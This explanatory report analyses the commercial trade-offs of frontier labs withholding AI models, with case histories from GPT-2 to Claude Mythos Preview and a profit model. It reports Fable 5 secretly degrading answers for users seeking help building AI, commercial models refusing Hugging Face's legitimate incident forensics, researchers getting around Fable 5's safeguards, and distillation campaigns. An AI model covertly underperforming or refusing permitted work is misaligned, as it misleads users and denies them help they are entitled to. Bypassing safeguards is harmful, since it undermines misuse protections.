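# The commercial cost of withholding a frontier AI model, and why one lab's restraint may not hold

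## What withholding a model means and what a lab weighs

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached at the time. Only a handful of companies, known as labs, build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Labs usually sell a finished model to anyone who will pay. Withholding a finished model means not offering it to the general public, either temporarily or permanently.

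The mildest form of withholding is delay. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the request of the US government, which wanted to look for security threats first. Reuters reported that a small group of vetted partners got the model in the meantime, and that OpenAI described the arrangement as temporary.

In a restricted release, the lab offers a model only to customers or partners it has chosen. A lab can also sell a model to everyone and withhold part of what it can do, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it released a single underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same model with safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as an upgrade to Claude Mythos Preview. The company kept the split when it upgraded both models later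 in the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.

The strictest form of withholding is internal-only use, in which the lab runs the model itself and sells no access to it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. It launched GPT-5 that August but withheld the mathematics model. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney expected the delay to last months.

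These forms overlap. GPT-5.6 was delayed for the public and given a restricted release to the partners. Nearly every model also goes through a period of internal use while staff test and refine it. For the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that period lasted months, according to the AI Frontiers version of Acharya and Delaney's article. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Some researchers use "internal deployment" only for systems that no one outside the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition, because a lab can use a model for its own most sensitive research while also selling it, and proposes "unreleased models" for the ones that outsiders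 cannot access. The distinction matters later in this report, for estimating what a lab gains from using a model in-house.

### How a lab earns money

Labs sell access to their models through three main channels. Developers and businesses connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface, or API, and pay per token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic's base price for Fable 5.1 is $10 per million tokens the customer sends and $50 per million the model writes. Individuals mostly pay a flat subscription, which starts at $20 a month for Claude. Large companies sign enterprise contracts that reserve capacity at a fixed rate. According to the investment site InterCapital, the API brings Anthropic the most revenue, and reserved contracts have the highest margin. InterCapital also notes that API customers make no minimum commitment, so they can move their spending elsewhere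 at once.

Anthropic's accounts, which it had to publish when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, are a good guide to the sums involved. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reported from the prospectus that revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September. Third-quarter revenue alone was $16.96 billion, according to the research site Sacra.

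The largest cost is compute, the computing capacity a lab uses to train and run its models. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Compute is scarce because a lab needs the same chips to serve paying customers, train its next model and run its own research. It cannot quickly get more, because it can only use data centres that are already built and equipped. Labs therefore book capacity far ahead. Tully adds up seven Anthropic contracts worth $630 billion, of which 70% by value are non-cancellable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates the commitments at about $800 billion and expects the company to need more. The prospectus left the total blank, which may explain some of the gap.

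On the second-quarter figures, compute cost about 48 cents for each dollar of sales. If a lab lost a dollar of sales by withholding a model and could return the chips, it would lose about 52 cents, before other costs. Under a non-cancellable contract it cannot return them, so it loses nearly the whole dollar unless it finds other work for the chips.

Some developers release open-weight models, either instead of selling access or alongside it. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, which are the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. The developer cannot recall the copies, so the release is permanent. But people who can download a model may not be able to run it. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended running the model on at least 64 specialised chips linked together. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey,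 2026) cites this recommendation to show how large the gap between downloading and using a model can be.

### Two reasons to hold back

Fear of misuse is the reason labs give most openly for withholding a model. The skill that lets a model find and fix a software flaw also lets it write an attack on that flaw. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows. When Anthropic first previewed these models, it said wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted use of its most cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, government bodies and corporate partners.

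Labs also fear that rivals will copy a model through its outputs, a technique called distillation. The copier sends a strong model a very large number of prompts, stores the answers, and trains its own weaker model to produce similar ones. It may also ask the strong model to write out its reasoning step by step or to grade other answers, and train on those outputs too. The method is common and often legitimate, since labs distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Fortune (2026), reporting the charge, raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during the campaign by the lab MiniMax,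 MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Copying can therefore begin almost as soon as a model is released, whereas outsiders cannot copy a model they cannot query, unless they steal it.

One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a middle course, in which a lab trains a large model, keeps it, and sells only smaller models distilled from it, because the large one is uneconomic to run for customers and releasing it "risks distillation". Of the 20 people in that study who clearly addressed whether labs would release models capable of AI research, half expected labs to keep them to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. Twenty forecasts are weak evidence of what labs will do, and there is even less direct evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that researchers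 know far less about how labs decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases.

### The decision as an inequality

Commey gives the starting point. A private lab choosing a release policy *r* would maximise

*U*(*r*) = *π*(*r*) − *χJ*(*r*)

where *π* is the lab's profit under that policy, *J* is the total harm that follows, discounted to the present, and *χ* (chi) is the share of that harm that the lab itself bears. The lab prefers withholding to general release when *U* is higher for withholding. Profit in this formula is a single lump. Split into the things that withholding adds and takes away, the condition becomes

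*χH* + *D* + *V* > *M* + *L* + *K*

On the left, *H* is the harm that withholding avoids, *D* is the value it protects from copying, and *V* is the value of internal use. On the right, *M* is the profit margin on the sales the lab forgoes, *L* is the later profit lost from customers who leave and do not come back, and *K* is the extra cost of raising capital if investors see the missing product as a sign of weakness. Withholding pays if the left side, counting only the harm the lab would have borne, is greater than the right.

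The share *χ* is the hardest term to estimate. A lab bears some of the harm its model does through lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation, but most of the rest falls on strangers. A lab's legal structure can raise its share. Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated public purpose (*Form S-1*, 2026). That duty doesn't specify how much weight each should get, and Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks the company plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

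The internal term *V* is easy to overstate, because a lab can use a model in-house while also selling it, and so gets most of the benefit without withholding it. *V* should include only what withholding adds, which is the chips that customers would have used and the head start over rivals who would otherwise have rented the same model. That head start may be very valuable to a lab that expects AI to speed up AI research, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as a bet that it will.

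Anthropic's share sale shows why a lab cares about *K*. It raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At a price 1% lower, the same shares would have brought in about $0.8 billion less.

### Why the answer turns on catch-up time

Almost every term changes when another developer offers a comparable system, meaning one that does the task in question about as well. The effect on *H* is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that the model, once on sale, would do harm at a steady rate of *h* a year, and that the lab withholds it for good. Withholding prevents that harm only until the people who would have misused the model can get a comparable system. If, as in Commey's model, the chance of their getting one is a constant *λ* per year, the average wait is 1/*λ* years. With a yearly discount rate *ρ*, the harm avoided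 is worth

*H* = *h* / (*ρ* + *λ*)

against *h*/*ρ* if no comparable system ever came. Commey's illustrative values are a discount rate of 0.35 and an average wait of a little over a year for a sophisticated adversary. On those numbers even permanent withholding avoids only 27% of the harm it would avoid in a world without substitutes. Cut the average wait to six months, which is about how far open-weight systems trailed closed ones in British government cyber tests in July 2026, and the figure drops to 15%. The discount rate is high and the numbers are for illustration, but a lower rate would make the proportion smaller still.

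Protection from copying also fades, since a rival that has built an equal model has little reason to distil this one. The research head start fades too. The costs on the other side of the inequality grow, because the lab loses more customers when buyers can get a better model elsewhere, and raising capital becomes more expensive when investors can see which lab is selling that model.

Lost margin, *M*, could rise or fall when a rival catches up. While the lab has the only model of its class, withholding it means forgoing a premium price, but most customers keep buying the older product. After a rival catches up, the lab could no longer charge that premium, but it also starts to lose sales of the older product. *M* rises overall only if those sales are worth more than the premium was.

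Without seeing its rivals' unreleased work, the lab has to judge how long they will take to catch up. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, estimated that in early 2026 the top companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of anything the public could use. If that is right, a lab may withhold a model when a competitor already has an equally capable one internally.

### Paying the lab and helping the world

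Public argument often conflates whether withholding a model pays the lab with whether it benefits the world. Withholding benefits the world if *H* exceeds the benefits that users go without. *χ* drops out of this inequality because all of the harm counts. Most of the commercial terms drop out too, because a customer who changes labs is a loss to one and a gain to the other, and cheaper shares cost the old owners roughly what they save the new ones. Copying is a partial exception, since Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which would make some copying a source of harm as well as a loss of business.

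A lab may therefore withhold either more or less than the public interest warrants. It may withhold too much because restricted access protects its subscription revenue, its usage data and its customers' dependence on it. Commey observes that the lab keeps these benefits whether or not the restriction delays any attackers. A lab that bears little of the harm may release too much, because it earns the sales revenue while most of the damage falls on other people.

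Withholding a model can mean giving up security benefits. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. Its team first tried to analyze the evidence with frontier models behind commercial APIs, but those models refused requests that contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines.

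## AI models that were held back, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

Labs have publicly withheld finished models several times since 2019. Today's free chatbots are far stronger than any model in the cases from 2019 to 2022, but those cases are still useful because the executives involved have since said what they think of their decisions. The most complete case is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

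### History: GPT-2 (2019)

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full model, saying that people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It then published larger versions in what it called a staged release, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside partners looked for signs of misuse and studied how to detect machine-written text.

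Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2 on 22 August, 75 days before OpenAI released the original. They estimated that training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that anyone with that budget could do the same, so keeping the model private mainly hampered people trying to detect its output. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had built a replica earlier that summer and decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI, but his restraint made no difference once Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs. In September, Salesforce released a slightly larger text model.

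OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for 264 days and lost no sales, because it had nothing to sell until the following year. Its reputation among researchers suffered, and some accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is only weak evidence that the danger was imaginary, since would-be abusers had only the smaller versions for the first six months.

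### History: LaMDA and the first Claude (2022)

Google showed LaMDA, a model built for open-ended conversation, at its developer conference in May 2021. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public use it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left Google in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups of outsiders try LaMDA in a tightly limited app.

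Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, in the spring according to the company and in the summer according to Time magazine. Anthropic used the model for safety research and did not sell it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Time in 2024 that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build more powerful systems.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the race began anyway. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by the end of January. Google's management declared a "code red", according to The New York Times, and on 6 February 2023 the company announced Bard, a chatbot built on a smaller version of LaMDA. Bard's launch advertising contained a mistake about the James Webb telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google opened Bard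 to people on a waiting list in March and dropped the list in most countries on 10 May.

Anthropic began selling Claude to businesses in March 2023 and opened a public website for it in July. It said it could now release Claude because the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. This is an argument from marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with available models. That added harm was small for a second chatbot once ChatGPT was out.

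Google's executives have both defended and regretted the delay. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that a mistake would hurt Google more than it would hurt a start-up, because people had to be able to trust Google's answers. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, and that in 2022 the chatbot was not yet good enough for people to accept it from Google. That December Sergey Brin, one of the founders, said the company had invested too little and had been too scared to release a chatbot that said dumb things.

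Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back. That is the most concrete figure for what the delay cost Google, but Google was paying for people and technology, so it is a poor measure of lost sales.

Amodei told Time that he suspected withholding Claude was right, though the choice was not clear-cut. Time reported that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars but did not explain the estimate, which seems very hard to calculate. OpenAI had been selling similar models to developers for months without much public notice, and ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI's own staff. A Claude chatbot released in the summer of 2022 might have become equally famous, or it might have gone unnoticed. The loss was also not permanent. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview with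 Emily Chang, Amodei said that Anthropic had become the AI company with the most revenue.

### History: image generators (2022)

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It admitted users gradually from a waiting list, blocked violent and sexual images, and said it wanted to learn about the system's risks before opening it further. Google described a rival system, Imagen, in May but released neither the code nor a public demonstration. Its researchers said they held back because people could misuse the system and because they had trained it partly on unfiltered web data containing pornography and racist stereotypes.

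Midjourney, a small independent lab, opened its image generator to the public in July. On 22 August the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model it had developed with academic researchers and the company Runway. The model ran on a good home graphics card, and users could delete its filter for sexual images. Some soon used it to make pornographic images of real people, which OpenAI's and Google's restrictions on their own models did nothing to prevent.

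OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September, 175 days after announcing the model and 37 days after Stable Diffusion came out. By then more than 1.5 million people were using DALL-E 2. Google waited much longer with Imagen, offering it to cloud customers in 2023 and putting it in a free public tool only in February 2024.

It is hard to say that OpenAI or Google lost much money by holding back their image models. At first, investors rewarded Stability for openly releasing Stable Diffusion. The company raised $101 million in October 2022 at a valuation of about $1 billion. But anyone could run the model without paying Stability, and the company was short of cash by the time its founder resigned as chief executive in March 2024. OpenAI and Google did lose the attention of artists and programmers, who built a large body of free tools around Stable Diffusion.

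### Claude Mythos Preview (2026)

Fortune reported the existence of Anthropic's model in March 2026 after an accidental data leak (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). On 7 April Anthropic announced it as Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available.

Anthropic began a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. Eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. So could more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated. It also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software.

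Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking. Over a few weeks, its staff had used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

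Anthropic had not trained the model for security work. The skill came from general training in coding and reasoning, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The article also reported that 99% of the flaws remained unfixed at the time of the announcement. This is the strongest argument for delay, because anyone with access to the model could have looked for the same flaws before the maintainers repaired them. Anthropic wrote that such skills would soon spread to other developers, and that it wanted defenders to start first. It planned to use a weaker model to test the safeguards that a wider release would need.

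Claude Opus 4.7 went on sale on 16 April. Anthropic published a chart in which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several tests but lost to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*. The chart showed customers how much better Mythos Preview was, though they could not buy it.

#### What OpenAI did

OpenAI responded within a week. On 14 April it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) noted that the model could also analyse compiled software for weaknesses, which the standard version could not. Only customers in the highest tiers of OpenAI's vetting programme could apply for it.

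OpenAI was withholding much less than Anthropic, though their policies looked similar. Ordinary GPT-5.4 stayed on general sale, and only the more permissive variant required vetting. The programme, which dated from February, was also far larger than Glasswing. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also argued that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that its existing safeguards were good enough for broad sale of its current models and probably of the stronger ones to come.

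The stronger one, GPT-5.5, came nine days later. OpenAI began selling it to ChatGPT subscribers on 23 April and to developers the next day, with tighter filters on security requests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the model's scores on two tests that Anthropic had also used for Mythos Preview. CyberGym tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests how well it does long tasks on a computer's command line.

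| Model | On general sale | CyberGym | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | before Mythos Preview was announced | 79.0% | 75.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | never | 83.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 81.8% | 82.7% |

Sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could use a model that was about as good as Mythos Preview on these tests. Developers paid $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for it, about a fifth and a quarter of the Mythos Preview prices. GPT-5.4, which was already on sale when Anthropic made its announcement, was only four points behind Mythos Preview on CyberGym.

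The scores probably make the two models look more alike than they were. A benchmark built on known flaws does not measure how well a model finds unknown flaws or chains them into a full attack, the two skills on which Anthropic had based its warning. Still, customers who wanted a model for ordinary programming could now get Mythos-like performance from OpenAI.

#### How long it lasted

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Developers paid $10 for every million tokens they sent to Fable 5 and $50 for every million it wrote, double what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8, its best model on general sale until then. Opus 4.8 answered requests that filters flagged as risky. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 then because it had more confidence in these safeguards. Anthropic said that at least 95%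 of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

Fable 5 was publicly available for three days. On 12 June the US government forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models on sale, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*) that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

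In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July. Anthropic had held back for 63 days by choice, and the government then imposed almost three more weeks. Anthropic had argued in April that the risk justified keeping the model from the public, but in June it objected when the government did the same to the version with safeguards. These positions are compatible if the safeguards worked, but that was in dispute.

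Anthropic kept the fully capable model restricted. In October 2026 it replaced Glasswing with a larger programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

#### What it cost

Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially, according to the published summary of his Bloomberg interview. The summary puts the cost of an earlier decision to cut off customers in China at several hundred million dollars, but includes no figure for Mythos. Anthropic's sales more than doubled that quarter, so any loss reduced its growth and is not visible in the accounts.

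Other costs are easier to identify. The $100 million of free use was valued at Anthropic's own prices, and the computing would have cost less. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards against misuse. It also began to keep business customers' data from the new models for 30 days to investigate attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the data retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Anthropic had previously promised some of them that it would keep none of their data.

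### Why did Anthropic hold Mythos back?

Anthropic said that it restricted the model purely for safety. Critics have proposed three other reasons: Anthropic lacked the chips to serve the model, wanted to stop rivals from copying it, or wanted publicity. More than one of these reasons could be true.

#### Danger

Outsiders could check the evidence that the model was dangerous. Maintainers confirmed and patched the flaws in OpenBSD, the video software and Linux. By June the model had found 271 new flaws in Firefox, according to Amodei. Anthropic also followed the plan it had announced, first trying its new safeguards on Opus 4.7 and then releasing a public version once it trusted them.

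OpenAI's quick reply with GPT-5.5 weakens the case for withholding Mythos Preview. If GPT-5.5 was nearly as dangerous, keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave defenders only about two weeks. If it was much less dangerous, the delay gave them more time, but no public test measured the difference well. The Bloomberg columnist Lee (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that by May outside analysts were suggesting Mythos was a smaller advance than Anthropic had implied.

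#### Shortage of chips

The best evidence for this explanation is a draft blog post that Anthropic accidentally made public before the announcement. The Information's *Anthropic's Success Sparks Server Crunch* quoted the draft, in which Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The April announcement gave safeguards as the condition for release and left efficiency out.

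Anthropic was short of chips. Amodei told Chang that the company had planned for computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, and that revenue had more than tripled in one quarter. He said more chips were available but might take "a month or two" to get. Customers complained of outages, and in the weeks before Opus 4.7 some accused Anthropic of making Opus 4.6 worse to free up chips for Mythos. Anthropic denied diverting any chips.

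In June, the price of a Mythos-class model fell by 60% from the preview to Fable 5, which suggests but does not prove that the model had become cheaper to run. Anthropic still rationed Fable 5 when it returned in July. For a week, subscribers could spend at most half their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to pay for it separately.

But a chip shortage cannot explain everything. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, so they cost Anthropic about the same to serve. If chips had been the only problem, Anthropic would have had no reason to sell Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to a vetted few. A company short of chips can also ration by price, and Anthropic was already charging five times the Opus rate for Mythos Preview.

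The shortage probably also lowered the commercial cost of withholding Mythos Preview. Chips used to serve it to the public could not also have served Opus, and demand for Opus already exceeded what Anthropic could supply. Withholding the new model therefore gave up only the extra profit that Mythos would have earned on the same chips.

#### Protection from copying

Anthropic had already accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, so it had a clear interest in keeping Mythos away from labs that wanted to distil it. Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that distillation is the central weakness of the business, because labs lose billions building the best models and free copies, mostly Chinese, soon appear. On that view, a lab gains for as long as rivals cannot query its best model.

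Anthropic designed Fable 5 to hand requests that look like attempts at distillation to Opus 4.8, as it does with dangerous security questions. At launch, the model also gave worse answers to users who asked for help building advanced AI systems, without telling them. Anthropic had explained in the model's technical documentation that it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, another article in The Batch, reported that programmers were furious. Anthropic quickly changed the policy so that Fable 5 tells users when it refuses such a request or hands it to a weaker model.

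All of this evidence concerns June. Anthropic did not mention copying when it announced Mythos Preview in April, and a desire to hinder rivals in June does not establish why it withheld the model two months earlier. At most, the evidence shows that withholding the model protected it from copying and that Anthropic valued that protection.

#### Publicity

The Batch compared the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, when a company also advertised a model's power by saying it was too dangerous to release. It said Anthropic's caution might be justified but also had "elements of a publicity stunt". As long as Mythos stayed ahead of competitors, it argued, Anthropic had little to lose by generating publicity while it prepared the commercial version. Thompson also sympathises with the cynics, though he found Fable 5 so much better than other models that he could believe the security concerns were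 real. Suspicion grew because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public about a week before it released Fable 5.

Almost nothing could refute this explanation. Anthropic made a dramatic announcement, recruited famous partners and published a long technical report, as a company would whether it sincerely wanted to warn software maintainers or wanted attention. The share filing doesn't help much either. It came just before the release, so it is better evidence of why Anthropic stopped withholding the model than of why it started.

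Danger is the best-supported of the four explanations, because it is the only one that easily explains why the unrestricted model is still not on general sale. The leaked draft makes it hard to believe Anthropic's claim that safety was the only reason for the delay in spring. Chips were probably a second reason. Copying is a plausible third, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

### What famous cases can show

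In all six cases, someone else offered a roughly comparable system before the lab released its own to the public. The table leaves out Imagen, whose public release came later than anyone else's.

| Model | Announced or built | Rival system public | Lab's own release to the public | Days behind rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 22 August 2019 (Brown replica) | 5 November 2019 | 75 |
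| LaMDA | 18 May 2021 | 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 10 May 2023 (Bard) | 161 |
| First Claude | Spring or summer 2022 | 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 11 July 2023 | 223 |
| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | 22 August 2022 (Stable Diffusion) | 28 September 2022 | 37 |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 (GPT-5.5) | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | 47 |

These cases lean heavily towards restraint that a rival overtook, so we cannot estimate from them how often that happens. People remember LaMDA because ChatGPT beat it to the public. If nobody had released a chatbot until Google was ready, LaMDA's long wait would have been unremarkable product development. Labs also shelve models without telling anyone, and those models never become cases.

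The dates also cannot prove that rivals forced any lab to release its model. OpenAI had already invited a million people to use DALL-E 2 a month before Stable Diffusion appeared, and it had begun releasing GPT-2 in steps well before the Brown replica. Google is the clearest example of a company reacting to a competitor. The evidence is what its managers did and said afterwards, which is stronger evidence than the order of events.

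The cases also cannot show how much harm withholding prevented, because nobody can observe the spam or break-ins that did not happen. In 2019 OpenAI's critics took the lack of misuse as proof that it had exaggerated the danger, but its defenders could take the same fact as proof that caution had worked.

These cases show that a lab's restraint can fail. In 2019, two recent graduates with $50,000 of computing undid one lab's decision to withhold a model, and in 2022 one open release gave people a way around two companies' filters on sexual images. The cases also show that a lab can withhold its best model and still grow very fast, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026. Estimating how often restraint fails would take a list of the models that labs finished but did not sell, and labs do not publish one.

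## Revenue lost while the best model is not for sale

Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, although its strongest model was on general sale for only three days of the quarter. A lab can grow this fast and still lose profit by withholding its best model. This loss, *M* in the first section, is the profit margin on the sales the lab forgoes. It depends mostly on how fast the new model's advantage fades and on whether the lab has spare chips to serve it.

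### A lead that wears away

By the time a lab can choose whether to sell a model, it has already paid to train it, so the training cost should not affect the choice. By withholding the model, the lab gives up only the margin on serving it, which is what customers pay minus the cost of the chips used to serve them.

The best public estimate of the gross margin on a frontier model comes from OpenAI's GPT-5. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) uses press reports to estimate what OpenAI earned between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship. Revenue was about $6 billion and the compute for answering users cost about $4 billion, a gross margin of roughly 30%. These figures include older models, because nobody outside the company can separate them. The $2 billion gross profit did not cover the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI had spent on research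 and development in the four months before the launch. GPT-5 had little time to earn that back, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Sevilla and colleagues suggest treating frontier models as infrastructure that depreciates very quickly.

An extra paying customer is worth more than the 30% margin suggests, because that margin includes the cost of serving free users. By the same estimates, 40% to 50% of the compute OpenAI used to answer people in 2025 went to users who paid nothing. If the split was similar while GPT-5 was the flagship, OpenAI kept at least 60 cents of each dollar that paying customers spent. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, put Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter of 2026 at about 44%, but the prospectus later showed that 52% of revenue was left after all compute costs. Sacra's *Anthropic* points out that those costs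 covered more than serving customers. The margin on serving alone was therefore probably higher than 52%.

Customers pay less each year for the same capability. Epoch AI, the research group that published the GPT-5 estimate, tracked the price of matching leading models' scores on six benchmarks. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. The steepest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure they would last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a narrower range for frontier models, a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, a capability sells for 24% to 32% less after a two-month delay.

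In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected list prices for hundreds of models and found that the price of economy models halved every 1.1 years and the price of mid-range models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed no clear decline. Many flagships now work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these models cost on average 31.5 times as much as models that don't.

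These findings are compatible. The top price stays high because a newer model soon replaces each leading one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a similar point in reply to the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord had argued that recent training methods improve models mainly by letting them use longer outputs, which keeps them expensive to run. Epoch AI answered that the cost of reaching any given level of capability still falls fast.

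Anthropic's prices have followed the same pattern. The price of a Mythos-class model fell by 60% between April and June 2026. An Opus model cost $25 per million output tokens in June, and the stronger Opus 5.5 now costs $20. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a lab finishes a model at month 0. If the lab sold it immediately, it would at first earn *m* dollars a month more than the lab's current model does. That premium shrinks evenly and reaches zero at month *T*, when rivals catch up whether or not the lab has released anything. After *t* months the premium is *m*(1 − *t*/*T*). The total the lab could earn from its lead is the area under this line, *mT*/2.

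A lab that waits until month *d* collects only the part of the triangle to the right of *d*. This smaller triangle is *T* − *d* months long and *m*(1 − *d*/*T*) high, so the lab earns

*m*(*T* − *d*)² / (2*T*)

and loses a share of 1 − (1 − *d*/*T*)² of the total.

A two-month delay, about as long as Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, costs the lab 56% of the premium if rivals need six months to catch up and 31% if they need twelve. The dollar losses are much closer together. With a starting premium of $100 million a month, the lab loses $167 million out of $300 million when *T* is six and $183 million out of $600 million when *T* is twelve, so it keeps far more with the longer lead.

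The first month of delay costs the most because the premium is highest then. With a six-month lead, the first month accounts for 31% of the total cost and the second for 25%.

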